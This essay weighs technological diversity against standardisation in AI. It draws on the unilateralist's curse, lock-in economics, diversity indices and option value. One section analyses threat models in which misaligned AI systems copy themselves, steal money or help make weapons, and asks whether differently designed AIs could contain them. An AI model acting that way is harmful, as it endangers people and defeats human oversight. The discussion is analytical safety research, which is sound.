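A catastrophe can also follow from an honest mistake about whether to act. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take an action alone. If the action is harmful, the member most likely to take it is the one who most overestimates its benefits. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin did, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

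If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be beneficial, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one makes that mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and people's estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1. One person then makes the mistake with probability 0.16. The probability that at least one person does is about 0.5 with four people and 0.58 with five.

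AI companies could face this problem when deciding whether to publish a powerful model for anyone to download, because a company cannot recall the copies afterwards. The problem can arise even if their models are identical, as long as the companies judge the danger differently. A mistaken release would be less likely if they all made the same errors of judgement.

Sharing information can help, but people may still disagree. Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend that each person also consider why nobody else has acted, and demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, where actions have an average value of zero, each of two people should act only if they estimate the action's value at more than 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. A simpler rule is to defer to a law or institution that decides for the group.

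Deference can do harm if the group is wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not support a general rule of conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everyone's agreement. For example, one company that underestimates the danger could spoil a pause that all the others want.

### AI systems that restrain one another

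The opposing view is that a variety of systems is the best protection against the failure of any one of them. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue that perfect alignment is impossible, so society should prepare for misaligned systems instead of relying on a single system meant to be perfect. They propose building AI agents with deliberately different objectives, such as following strict rules, producing the best outcomes, or seeking the truth. Each agent would be only partly aligned with human interests, but the others could oppose it when it went wrong.

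At its best, this proposal offers people other AIs of similar ability to help them detect or resist one that becomes dangerous. Neither a single project nor a set of identical systems can offer that help. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) compares the proposal to a natural ecosystem, in which no one system dominates and the others can counterbalance harmful behaviour.

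The mathematical argument relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every computer program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. An earlier, longer version of the study, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), describes a hypothetical AI agent that simulates a program and settles on a constant output only if the program stops. A procedure that could determine whether any given agent's behaviour will settle would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

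This rules out a perfect test for every conceivable agent, but it does not show that every agent is misaligned or that nobody can prove a particular one safe. Programmers can prove that many individual programs stop, even though no method works for all programs. Developers could likewise restrict an AI system to designs or actions they can check, although that might make it less useful. The proof also does not establish how likely an actual AI system is to cause harm.

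The proof also doesn't favour a group of differing agents over one. If nobody can predict every agent's behaviour, nobody can guarantee that the agents will restrain one another. In the 2025 version, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that the same proof makes steering an AI impossible. Their conclusion that people could still steer agents or work with friendly ones to counter a harmful one therefore needs separate evidence.

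They also argue that the chance of all the agents becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows, if their objectives are unrelated. This is the same as the earlier calculation of total failure. If each of ten independent agents has a 0.1 chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is 0.65. The proposal reduces weakest-link risk only if the other agents can stop the harmful one.

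Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested the idea in debates on ten ethical topics, including euthanasia, universal basic income and the exploitation of natural resources. In one set of debates, a human expert tried to provoke commercial chatbots. The other set used open-weight models, two of which were instructed to argue for contrary or extreme views. The models took turns commenting, and each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row.

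The researchers analysed 1,029 comments, grouping them by meaning and scoring how far each model's opinions shifted. The score weighted changes in meaning at 40 per cent, complexity at 30 per cent and emotional tone at 30 per cent. The commercial models' comments formed at most five groups at a time, while the open models' comments formed more than twelve. The open models' opinions also shifted often, whereas the commercial models' opinions seldom did.

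Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this variety as resilience, because the open models were less likely to settle on one harmful view. But two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the models arguing for extreme positions. A model that others can easily persuade to abandon a bad view may be just as easy to persuade to adopt one. The commercial models' safeguards protected them from provocation, but might also make them harder to correct if they were already misaligned.

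The experiment cannot show that openness caused the difference, because the commercial models faced one human provocateur and the open models faced two AI ones. The opinion score could also count a change in tone or complexity as a change of opinion. Most importantly, the experiment measured what models said to one another, not whether one group of AI systems could detect and stop another that was stealing money, copying itself or helping to make a weapon.

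Hector Zenil, the study's senior author, acknowledged some of these limits in an interview for Dolan's *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help solve the AI alignment* (2026). He called the results a "proof of principle" in a simplified setting, not a finished plan for governing AI. The article adds that diversity among AI systems does not stop people from using them maliciously.

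### Whether the others can stop a failure in time

The disagreement is over whether the remaining systems can contain a failed one before the harm becomes irreversible. Suppose that two of five projects have aligned their AI, while in another scenario a single project has a two-in-five chance of doing so. The five projects are certain to produce three misaligned systems, but also two aligned ones. The single project has a 60 per cent chance of producing a misaligned system, with no other system of similar ability to oppose it. The five projects are safer if two aligned systems can usually contain three misaligned ones, but the single project is safer if even one misaligned system can cause a disaster despite the aligned ones.

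A small calculation shows how good containment has to be. Let *p* be each system's chance of failing, and *k* the proportion of failures that the other systems contain in time. If the failures are independent and *k* is the same for each, the chance of at least one uncontained failure among *n* systems is

1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *k*)]^*n*

With *p* at 0.1, the others must contain the following share of failures to make the group as safe as one system alone, or as several that always fail together:

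| Independent systems | At least one fails | Failures the others must contain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 49% |
| 4 | 0.34 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 90% |

If the remaining systems contain 90 per cent of failures, four different systems have a 0.04 chance of an uncontained failure, less than half the risk of a single system. If they contain half, the chance is 0.19, nearly twice the risk of a single system. A larger group has to contain a larger share of failures to be as safe as a single system, though it may also have more working systems to contain them.

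Nobody knows the true share, and it surely differs between harms. Other AI systems may be able to detect a fraudulent payment and help a bank reverse it, or find and repair a fault in a damaged website. But if someone steals a dangerous model from one company, the thief still has it no matter how many other companies kept theirs secure. If a deadly virus were released, aligned systems might help scientists design a vaccine, but some people would die first.

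People who expect containment to fail think attack is easier than defence, because human bodies are fragile, threats can force people to comply, and an AI can copy itself wherever it finds enough computing power. People who expect containment to work reply that a misaligned AI would be less dangerous among powerful aligned systems than if it had no rivals. Both views could be right at different times. Today's AI systems may be weak enough for people and other systems to stop, while a later one might act too quickly or build weapons too destructive for any defence.

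Containment also restores the benefit of different designs. A checker may be too lenient towards mistakes that resemble its own, as Goel and colleagues found with AI graders. One whose design differs from that of the system it checks is more likely to notice that system's mistakes. A checker that can only raise an alarm or block an action adds little danger, though it will sometimes stop harmless work, just as either program could stop the trains in Gothenburg. A checker that can attack other systems or seize their computers is one more system that could fail catastrophically.

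## Why alternative technologies disappear

A hospital can use a different kind of AI as a backup or a checker only if somebody still makes one. In a meadow with two species of grass, competition can preserve both without anyone intervening. If each grass competes more strongly with its own kind than with the other, a grass that becomes rare can spread because most of its neighbours belong to the other species. In Loreau and de Mazancourt's symmetrical community, a very rare species beside one at full capacity grows at a rate of *r*(1 − β), where *r* is its growth rate without crowding and β is the strength of competition between species relative to competition within a species. The rare species recovers as long as β is below 1.

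A rare technology has few suppliers, few engineers who can repair it and few users whose experience could improve it. This makes it less attractive, so it often becomes rarer still. Its popular rival benefits from what economists call increasing returns, where each adoption makes the technology more worthwhile for the next adopter.

Klinger and colleagues trace increasing returns to several sources. Developing a technology costs much the same however many people use it, so the cost per user is lower for a popular one. Some technologies are more useful when other people have them too. People also invest more in skills and equipment that suit a popular technology. Deep learning's main ideas dated from the 1950s and 1980s, but it flourished only in the 2010s, partly because chips designed for video games happened to suit it. The researcher Sara Hooker calls this kind of luck winning a "hardware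 lottery". Deep learning's success then attracted money for more data and computing power.

### How a chance lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where many people get cars at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it. An observer who knew the drivers' preferences could not predict from them which side would win.

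Arthur's model has a long line of buyers who choose between technologies A and B. Each must replace old equipment, so nobody can wait. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose that the two technologies start with these values, and that each adoption adds 0.1 to a technology's value for later buyers:

| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
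| Prefers A | 11 | 8 |
| Prefers B | 9 | 10 |

At first, buyers follow their own preferences. But once A leads by 11 adoptions, its extra value of 1.1 outweighs the other group's 1-point preference for B, and everyone chooses A. Likewise, everyone chooses B once it leads by 31. The random order of arrivals eventually produces one of these leads, and the market is then locked in. A is the better technology on average, with a value of 10 against 9, yet B has a 11/(11 + 31), or 26 per cent, chance of winning.

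Reversing the outcome costs more as the lead grows. When B is 31 adoptions ahead, a buyer who prefers A would choose it with a subsidy of just over 0.1, but when B is 1,000 ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 97.

Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites. If each adoption subtracted 0.1 instead of adding it, a technology that got ahead would become less attractive, and buyers would turn to the other. The lead would stay within fixed limits, and each technology would end up with about half the market. This is the closest parallel to a species that recovers when it becomes rare.

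The model makes lock-in look more certain than it is. Its returns increase without limit, but if the gains stopped after 20 adoptions, they could never exceed 2 points, and buyers who prefer A by 3 points would never leave it. Arthur also assumes that nobody owns the technologies, whereas a company that owned A might sell it cheaply at first to build a lead. But *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) notes that expectations can strengthen lock-in, since people avoid a technology they think others will abandon.

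In 1985 the economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of lock-in. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought machines that most typists could use. IIASA, the research institute that issued Arthur's 1983 paper, describes QWERTY as neither the most efficient nor the most practical layout. But the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for a better layout was weak. If they are right, typists have lost little by being locked in.

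### The light-water reactor

Nuclear power is a more consequential case. Most power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs use heavy water, or gas to cool the fuel and graphite to slow the neutrons. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

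Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the success of light water largely to early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy, which wanted reactors for submarines. Light water had a long head start when a civilian market appeared, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready. The Navy had the same effect as a run of early buyers who all happened to prefer B. The Navy's reasons had little to do with what an electricity company needs, since a submarine reactor has to be compact, whereas a power station mainly has to be cheap to run.

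Cowan says that light-water reactors have a reputation for being inferior to other designs. Their inferiority is difficult to prove because the rival designs never received comparable funding or operating experience. Lock-in thus prevents people from gathering the evidence that would show whether it did any harm. The lock-in to light water was also incomplete, since Canada went on building heavy-water reactors.

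### Why researchers avoid the second-best technology

Buyers can choose only among technologies that somebody has developed. In *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), the economist Daron Acemoglu modeled researchers who can improve either the leading technology or an alternative that is inferior today but that society may need later. Demand may move from one to the other at an unpredictable time. In the model, researchers in a market do too little work on the alternative, because someone else will probably improve on their version before anyone wants to buy it.

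A calculation simpler than Acemoglu's model shows the effect. Let *p* be the yearly chance that society switches to the alternative, *z* the yearly chance that a newer invention supersedes a given improvement, and *i* the yearly rate at which people discount later benefits. An improvement to the leading technology earns money until someone supersedes it or society switches, so it is worth 1/(*i* + *z* + *p*) times its yearly profit. An improvement to the alternative earns nothing unless the switch comes first, which multiplies its value by *p*/(*i* + *z* + *p*). Its profits then last until someone supersedes it, and are worth 1/(*i* + *z*) times the yearly amount. Dividing the second reward by the first gives

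relative reward to the inventor = *p*/(*i* + *z*)

Society's gain does not end when a newer version appears, because the newer version builds on the older one. Leaving out *z* therefore gives

relative value to society = *p*/*i*

If *p* and *i* are both 2 per cent and *z* is 8 per cent, work on the alternative is worth as much to society as work on the leading technology, but it pays the inventor only a fifth as much.

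Working on the alternative is somewhat more rewarding if nobody else does, because nobody will supersede the improvement before the switch. The relative reward then rises from 0.2 to 0.6. This is a weak version of the advantage that a rare species has. David Danks made a similar point in 2023 when he told Mols that, as an entrepreneur, he would stay far away from deep learning because he could not compete with the big technology companies. But a reward of 0.6 is still too low to attract anyone who cares only about profit. At these rates of *i* and *z*, such a researcher would start work on the alternative only if the yearly chance of a switch were above about 4.5 per cent, whereas society would benefit more from the alternative whenever that chance is above 2 per cent.

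According to Klinger and colleagues, Bryan and Lemus (2017) reach the related conclusion that when discoveries build on one another, firms race to pursue the research that pays soonest, at the expense of research with larger long-term benefits.

Acemoglu regards a diversity of researchers as a partial remedy, because people with unusual interests, skills or beliefs may work on the alternative even though it pays less. Suppose that 50 of a field's 1,000 researchers enjoy working on the alternative enough to accept 60 per cent of the usual reward. They will keep it in development, but there is no reason to expect that 50 is the right number or that the technology they enjoy is the one society will need. As more join, they supersede one another's work more often, which pushes the reward back towards a fifth.

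Neural networks owe something to such enthusiasts. Klinger and colleagues quote an interview with the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, who took inspiration from backpropagation, the method that adjusts the links in a neural network to reduce its errors. For decades, backpropagation was elegant mathematics with few uses, until faster computers made it valuable. Enthusiasm helps less when research is expensive. Ahmed and Wahed, whom Klinger and colleagues cite, describe a "compute divide" separating large companies and their elite collaborators from smaller institutions. A researcher willing to accept less pay may still be unable to afford the computers needed to test an idea.

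### Measuring how much variety is left

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, divides diversity into variety (the number of types), balance (how evenly a system is divided among them) and disparity (how much they differ). Twenty species of beetle are less diverse than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Likewise, an electricity supply split equally among coal, nuclear and renewable power is more diverse than one split equally among lignite, brown coal, oil and gas, even though the second has more types.

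Stirling's formula combines all three:

D = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of two types, *d*ᵢⱼ is the disparity between them, and the sum includes each pair once. Suppose that two near-copies have a disparity of 0.1 and two very different technologies have a disparity of 1:

| Mixture | Types | D |
|---|---|---|
| One design | 1 | 0 |
| Two near-copies, half each | 2 | 0.025 |
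| Four near-copies, a quarter each | 4 | 0.0375 |
| One design with 95%, a very different one with 5% | 2 | 0.0475 |
| One design and a very different one, half each | 2 | 0.25 |

The score for a set of near-copies can't exceed 0.05, however many there are. A very different technology with 5 per cent of the market adds almost that much to the score.

The score depends on how people judge disparity, and Stirling offers the formula as a way to compare judgements, not as an objective measurement. For insurance, a natural measure of the disparity between two systems is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If the systems are equally variable, the variance of the mixture is then 1 − 2D times that of a single system. Four near-copies with a correlation of 0.9 have 0.925 times the variance of a single system, which matches the portfolio formula. A high score based on differences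 in design would not guarantee a lower variance, because systems that look different can fail on the same inputs.

Stirling also weighs diversity against performance. If the leading technology scores 100 and a completely different one scores 80, giving the weaker one a share *x* lowers average performance by 20*x* and adds *x*(1 − *x*) to D. If *w* is the value placed on each unit of D, the best share for the weaker technology is (1 − 20/*w*)/2. That is 10 per cent when *w* is 25 and 25 per cent when *w* is 40, but zero when *w* is 20 or less. People who disagree about the right share can see whether they differ over the performance gap, the disparity or the value of diversity.

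### AI research up to 2020

Klinger and colleagues used Stirling's formula to test whether AI research was narrowing. They collected 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before or alongside formal publication. They identified terms typical of the roughly 89,000 papers filed under four core AI categories, then used those terms to find AI papers in other fields. Software sorted the vocabulary of the abstracts into 750 topics, and the researchers discarded 193 that were too common or too hard to interpret.

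They measured diversity in three ways, each with several settings. The first was balance. The second was Stirling's formula, for which they counted topics as more different if they seldom appeared in the same paper. The third, economist Martin Weitzman's measure, adds up the differences between topics and ignores how many papers each one has. A field that was almost entirely deep learning could still score high on Weitzman's measure if a few people worked on very different methods. His measure is therefore better for finding which ideas researchers are still pursuing, while Stirling's formula better reflects how they divide their effort.

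The results suggest that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in the years before 2020. Research involving private companies tended to be less diverse and more influential than academic research. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other AI methods, social and ethical questions, and uses such as health care. Computer vision and language grew rapidly as shares of the field, while topics associated with symbolic methods declined.

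The study found stagnation, which is a milder finding than the disappearance of alternatives. About 60 per cent of the AI papers dated from after 2018, so a topic that kept its share had more papers in those few years than in all the earlier ones. A method can lose share in a fast-growing field and still gain researchers. The study also doesn't prove that companies caused the narrowing, since they may have joined the field because deep learning had started to work. It measures the variety of what people write about, which may differ from the variety of what they use.

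### Providers and designs since then

The data in Klinger and colleagues' study end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. By 2025 a few companies supplied most of the language models that businesses used. In July of that year the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, estimated from a survey that Anthropic had 32 per cent of business use through programming interfaces, OpenAI 25 per cent, Google 20 per cent and Meta 9 per cent. If many small providers shared the rest, the market was as concentrated as one with about 4.7 equal providers. But the correlation between the errors of leading models is often around 0.4, which reduces the protection this market gives to that of 1.9 independent providers. Most of the shortfall comes from similarity, so breaking up the largest companies would help less than one would expect from the market shares.

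Designs other than the standard transformer do survive. In May 2025 Google showed Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that starts from random noise and refines a whole block of text in several steps, instead of writing one word after another. In October 2025 IBM released Granite 4.0, a family of language models that includes versions built mostly from Mamba layers, with some transformer layers.

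Both are alternatives within deep learning. They train on similar text and can run on similar chips, which is partly why companies can afford to try them. A design that can use the leading technology's equipment avoids much of the disadvantage of being rare, but it also shares many causes of failure with that technology. A paradigm that needed different data, chips and skills would probably add more to Stirling's score, but it would be much harder to fund.

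### When standardising is the better choice

Increasing returns also bring real benefits, and keeping several technologies means giving some of them up. Suppose that each doubling of experience with a technology cuts its cost by 20 per cent. If society divides its experience equally between two designs that learn nothing from each other, each has one doubling less experience than a single design would have, and costs are 25 per cent higher. With four designs, they are 56 per cent higher. The extra cost is an insurance premium that people pay every year, whether or not the standard design fails.

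France built its main reactor fleet from a few standard light-water designs, which let its engineers apply what they learned at one plant to the next. In late 2021 its electricity company, EDF, found cracks in the pipes of one reactor and then in others. It kept about a dozen reactors shut for checks and repairs in 2022, during a European energy crisis. The shutdowns were a cost of standardising, which had saved France money for four decades. Whether a more varied fleet would have cost less overall depends on how those savings compare with the losses from the shutdowns.

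A technology may also be rare because it is worse. Stirling points out that deliberate diversification, by definition, favours options that people otherwise rate lower, and that appeals to diversity can help promote weak or marginal positions. Present performance is an unfair test of a neglected technology, but neglect doesn't show that it has promise. A better test is to compare how fast two technologies improve with the same additional money and computing power. If the alternative improves just as fast from a lower starting point, lack of investment may explain the gap in performance. If it stops improving early, investors were probably right not to fund it.

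The history of deep learning is evidence against the strictest view of lock-in. Neural networks were a minority approach for decades before they displaced the leading methods. Unlike an extinct grass, an idea can survive in old papers and a few laboratories and be revived later. But neural networks also benefited from chips developed with money from video-game players, and nobody can count on a similar accident for the next neglected method.

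Inventors often combine existing technologies, so developing several has a further benefit to weigh against the benefits of scale. Van den Bergh (2008) modelled this trade-off in *Optimal diversity*, and Zeppini and van den Bergh (2013) solved a more general version in *Optimal Diversity in Investments with Recombinant Innovation*. Their example is a car company that can invest in petrol engines, electric engines or both. If it develops both, it may also be able to build a hybrid. AlphaGo similarly combined deep learning with tree search.

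Let α be the share of the budget that goes to one parent technology and 1 − α the share that goes to the other. The chance of a successful combination is proportional to 4α(1 − α), which is highest when the shares are equal and zero when one parent gets everything. Returns to scale enter through an exponent *s*. If *s* is 1, doubling the investment in a technology doubles its value, and if *s* is 1.2, doubling the investment multiplies the value by 2.3. In the simplest case, the total value relative to complete specialisation is

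V = α^*s* + (1 − α)^*s* + C^*s* α^*s* (1 − α)^*s*

C measures the contribution of the combined technology. It increases with the chance of success and with the money available to develop the combination. For an equal split, the formula gives these values:

| Returns to scale (*s*) | V with no combination (C = 0) | V with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| 1.27 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
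| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

When *C* is 1, splitting the budget equally beats specialisation as long as *s* is below about 1.27. With no prospect of a combination, specialisation is better whenever *s* exceeds 1. Zeppini and van den Bergh contrast this with portfolio theory, which leaves out returns to scale and therefore usually recommends diversifying.

The best allocation also depends on the time horizon. In a version of the model where larger parent technologies are more likely to combine successfully, specialisation is best over short periods, but an equal split may become best over longer ones. Stronger returns to scale delay that switch, and strong enough returns prevent it. A company that has to show results within two years may therefore be right to specialise, while a government planning for thirty years may be right to divide its money. Both would need estimates of *s* and C to decide,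 and for AI paradigms those estimates are guesses.

This gain comes from invention, not insurance, and it can call for a different division of the budget. In Stirling's formula, the first few per cent given to a very different technology add the most diversity per unit of spending. In Zeppini and van den Bergh's model, with *s* at 1.2 and C at 1, giving 5 per cent to the other parent yields a total of 0.99, slightly worse than giving it nothing, although an equal split yields 1.06. A programme that small loses some of the benefits of scale and has little chance of producing a combination. It could still be worth paying for as a reserve if 5 per cent is enough to keep the technology usable.

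## What to preserve for later generations, and at what cost

People living now would pay to keep an unused technology alive, but those who eventually needed it might not be born yet. In *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law*, the lawyer Edith Brown Weiss (2008) sets out her theory of what one generation owes the next, which treats all generations as partners in using and caring for the Earth. Under this theory, each generation should pass on the planet in no worse condition than it received it, with fair access to its benefits. It should also conserve options for later generations by preserving the diversity of natural and cultural resources.

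Weiss borrows a device from the philosopher John Rawls and asks what a generation would want if it did not know when in history it would live. It would want the planet in at least as good a condition as any other generation had it. Good condition alone isn't enough, because nobody can predict what later people will value or need. In Weiss's example, farmers have widely adopted productive crop strains that are more vulnerable to changes in climate, while wild varieties that could help them adapt are disappearing.

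Weiss was writing about climate, but a way of building AI could also count as a cultural resource. The principle doesn't specify how much of it people must keep. The National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) summarises the principle as a duty not to restrict later generations' options "unduly", and Weiss says the principle should not require unreasonable sacrifices for needs nobody can specify. People have abandoned thousands of technologies, and nobody could afford to maintain them all.

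### When money can replace a lost technology

In *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, the economist Robert Solow argued that we owe all later generations the productive capacity to live well, rather than any particular asset. A society may use up a resource if it replaces it with something that serves as well. Solow made an exception for a few irreplaceable things that people value for themselves, such as Yosemite. People value most AI technologies only for what they do. On this view, a generation that let symbolic AI die out but left better schools and more scientific knowledge could have met its obligations in full.

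Money is also more flexible than a preserved technology. If only one of ten neglected methods will ever matter, someone who preserves a method at random will probably choose the wrong one. A fund could pay for whichever method people turned out to need.

But money helps only if there is something to buy. Daly, replying to a critic of sustainable development, points out that a fishing fleet is worthless to people who inherit no fish. A data centre full of chips designed for neural networks could be equally useless if people had to stop using neural networks.

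Extra money also can't speed up rebuilding much. If rebuilding a technology takes ten years because new experts have to learn by doing, doubling the budget may shorten the wait only slightly. So money is a good substitute for a preserved technology only when people can wait and can still hire the necessary skills.

General knowledge can replace some lost skills, since people who understand mathematics and computing can reconstruct an old method from its publications. This should become easier as AI gets better at research and programming. But if people need the alternative because they can no longer trust the dominant kind of AI, they may not be able to trust it to rebuild the alternative either.

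### Reducing risk and keeping a choice open

Preserving a technology may be worth the cost because it reduces risk. Baumgärtner and Quaas (2005), in *The private and public insurance value of conservative biodiversity management*, likewise describe the risk reduction from biodiversity as an insurance value to anyone who dislikes risk.

Insurance value can be measured in the meadow example. The first grass yields either 3 tonnes or 1 tonne, with equal probability. If the farmer values every doubling of the harvest equally, whether from 1 tonne to 2 or from 2 to 4, a certain harvest of √(3 × 1), or 1.73 tonnes, would be just as good. The average harvest is 2 tonnes, so the risk is equivalent to losing 0.27 tonnes. Planting half the meadow with an equally productive grass whose good years are unrelated to those of the first reduces that loss to 0.14 tonnes, so the second grass has an insurance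 value of 0.13 tonnes.

Mixing the first grass with the less productive one, which did well in the first's bad years, gave a steady harvest of 1.75 tonnes. This farmer would only just prefer that to the first grass alone. A farmer who didn't mind risk would get no insurance value from either mixture.

Option value, by contrast, doesn't depend on disliking risk. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop a wilderness when people may later learn how much it was worth. The OECD defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

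Suppose that a small research programme on a different paradigm costs 20 million dollars to maintain for ten years. Suppose also that there is a 0.1 probability that deep learning has a serious flaw that the alternative would avoid, and that people will know by the end of the ten years whether it does. If it does, developing the alternative will cost another 100 million dollars and bring benefits worth 500 million.

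A planner who had to decide today whether to develop the alternative would reject it, because the expected benefit is only 50 million. Waiting allows the planner to develop it only if the flaw appears, for an expected gain of 0.1 × (500 − 100), or 40 million. This gain is the option value, and it is twice the cost of the programme.

This calculation assumes that closing the programme would be final. If people could restart it later for an extra 50 million, closing it now would have an expected value of 0.1 × (500 − 100 − 50), or 35 million. Keeping it open is worth 40 − 20, or only 20 million. As long as a restart would still be worthwhile, keeping the programme is the better choice when

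*c* < *p* × *x*

Here *c* is the cost of keeping the technology, *p* is the chance of needing it, and *x* is the extra cost of restarting it, including any losses during the delay. In the example, *x* must exceed 200 million dollars. Solow's and Weiss's views therefore lead to different advice only for technologies that are hard to restart.

Option value can also be a reason not to spend. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates the wilderness problem to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of investment. In that theory, a company can gain by waiting before it makes an irreversible investment with uncertain returns. A factory making special chips for a neglected paradigm would be such an investment, because nobody could recover the money if the paradigm failed. A small research team keeps much the same option open and commits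 far less money.

### Ranking what to save

No budget will cover every neglected technology. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, considers how to preserve as much diversity as possible with limited money. Noah has an ark too small for every species, so he gives each one a score and loads those with the highest scores until the ark is full:

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is the species' distinctiveness, or how much it differs from the others. U is its direct value, and Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) gives the examples of cute pandas and useful goats. ΔP is how much protection raises the species' chance of survival, and C is the cost of protection.

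Weitzman's earlier *What to Preserve* (1993) explains why D and U are separate. People who want to save the whooping crane because it is majestic value the crane itself, not the diversity it adds. Similarly, a popular AI product may be very useful without adding much diversity.

The following values are invented. They compare a subsidy for a fourth AI provider, whose models resemble those of three others, with support for the small research programme:

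| | Fourth similar provider | Small distinct programme |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness (D) | 2 | 30 |
| Direct value (U) | 40 | 1 |
| Chance of survival without help | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of survival with help | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Gain in survival chance (ΔP) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cost over ten years (C), in millions of dollars | 200 | 20 |
| Score (R) | 0.021 | 0.775 |

The provider has a higher total value than the programme, 42 against 31. But the programme scores about 37 times as high, because each dollar does much more to preserve it.

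Distinctiveness is the hardest of these values to estimate, but in this example a large error would not change the ranking. If the programme's D were 5 instead of 30, its score would still be 0.15. The gain in survival matters more. If enthusiasts were likely to continue the work unpaid, and funding raised its chance of survival only from 0.97 to 0.98, the programme's score would fall to 0.016 and the provider would rank higher. A funder should therefore find out whether a neglected technology is about to disappear.

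Weitzman also found that the best policy protects some species fully and at most one partly, and gives the rest no more than minimal protection. Suppose two research programmes are interchangeable, and a budget can either guarantee the survival of one or give each an independent 0.5 chance. Splitting the money leaves only a 0.75 chance that at least one survives. So even someone who cares only about diversity may do better by concentrating the money.

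That result holds only if each extra dollar raises the chance of survival by the same amount. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, note that saving threatened Australian birds becomes more expensive as the risk of extinction approaches zero. Research may be similar, since a method's first five specialists probably do more to keep it alive than the next fifty. If so, paying for a few people in each of several fields could be better.

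Courtois and colleagues report that applications of Weitzman's rule have changed how some conservation money is spent, including in New Zealand. They consider the rule more suitable for gene banks and zoos than for the wild, because it ignores how species affect one another. Suppose a predator is worth 1.2 and its prey 1, and both cost the same to protect. Raising the prey's chance of survival by one point raises the predator's by 0.4 points, while raising the predator's by one point lowers the prey's by 0.2 points. With these effects counted, the predator scores 1.2 − 0.2, or 1, and the prey scores 1 + 0.4 × 1.2, or 1.48, so Noah should protect the prey.

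AI technologies can also depend on one another. Several symbolic methods rely on the programming language Prolog, for instance, so maintaining Prolog and teaching people to use it might do more good than funding any one of those methods.

### Rivals, research teams and archives

People can preserve a technology by keeping a rival product in use, by paying a team to continue research, or by storing the code, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the records of how developers built it. The entries in this table are rough judgements:

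| Form | Cost | Time before it could take over | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival in active use | Highest, though customers pay part of it | Hours to months, if there is spare capacity | Commercial pressure to copy the leader |
| Funded research team | Moderate | Years | No experience of large-scale use |
| Archive | Lowest | Days to run an old system, years to improve it | Nobody left who understands the technology |

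Daily use exposes faults that a laboratory would miss, and it keeps suppliers in business and skilled staff employed. A research team can train its own successors. Developers who hold an alignment method in reserve may have to switch to it quickly, so they need at least a team that has practised it.

Archives are so cheap that they can be the best choice when the technology will probably never be needed. Suppose that in the earlier example an archive would cost 1 million dollars over the decade, that restarting from it would cost an extra 150 million compared with having a team in place, and that restarting from nothing would cost an extra 300 million. Adding the cost of preservation to the expected cost of restarting gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

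| Chance of needing the technology | No preservation | Archive | Research team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 16 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 31 | 20 |

The archive is cheapest when the chance of needing the technology is 0.1, but the team is cheapest when the chance is 0.2. This comparison depends heavily on how much an archive reduces the cost of restarting.

### What an archive leaves out

Seed banks have long dealt with this problem. The seeds of many crops survive for decades when dried and frozen, but they slowly die, so staff have to germinate samples periodically and grow fresh seed when too few sprout. In 2015 crop researchers who had lost access to their seed bank near Aleppo during the Syrian war withdrew duplicates from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, then grew new stocks in Lebanon and Morocco. The duplicates were useful because people who knew how to grow them were still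 working.

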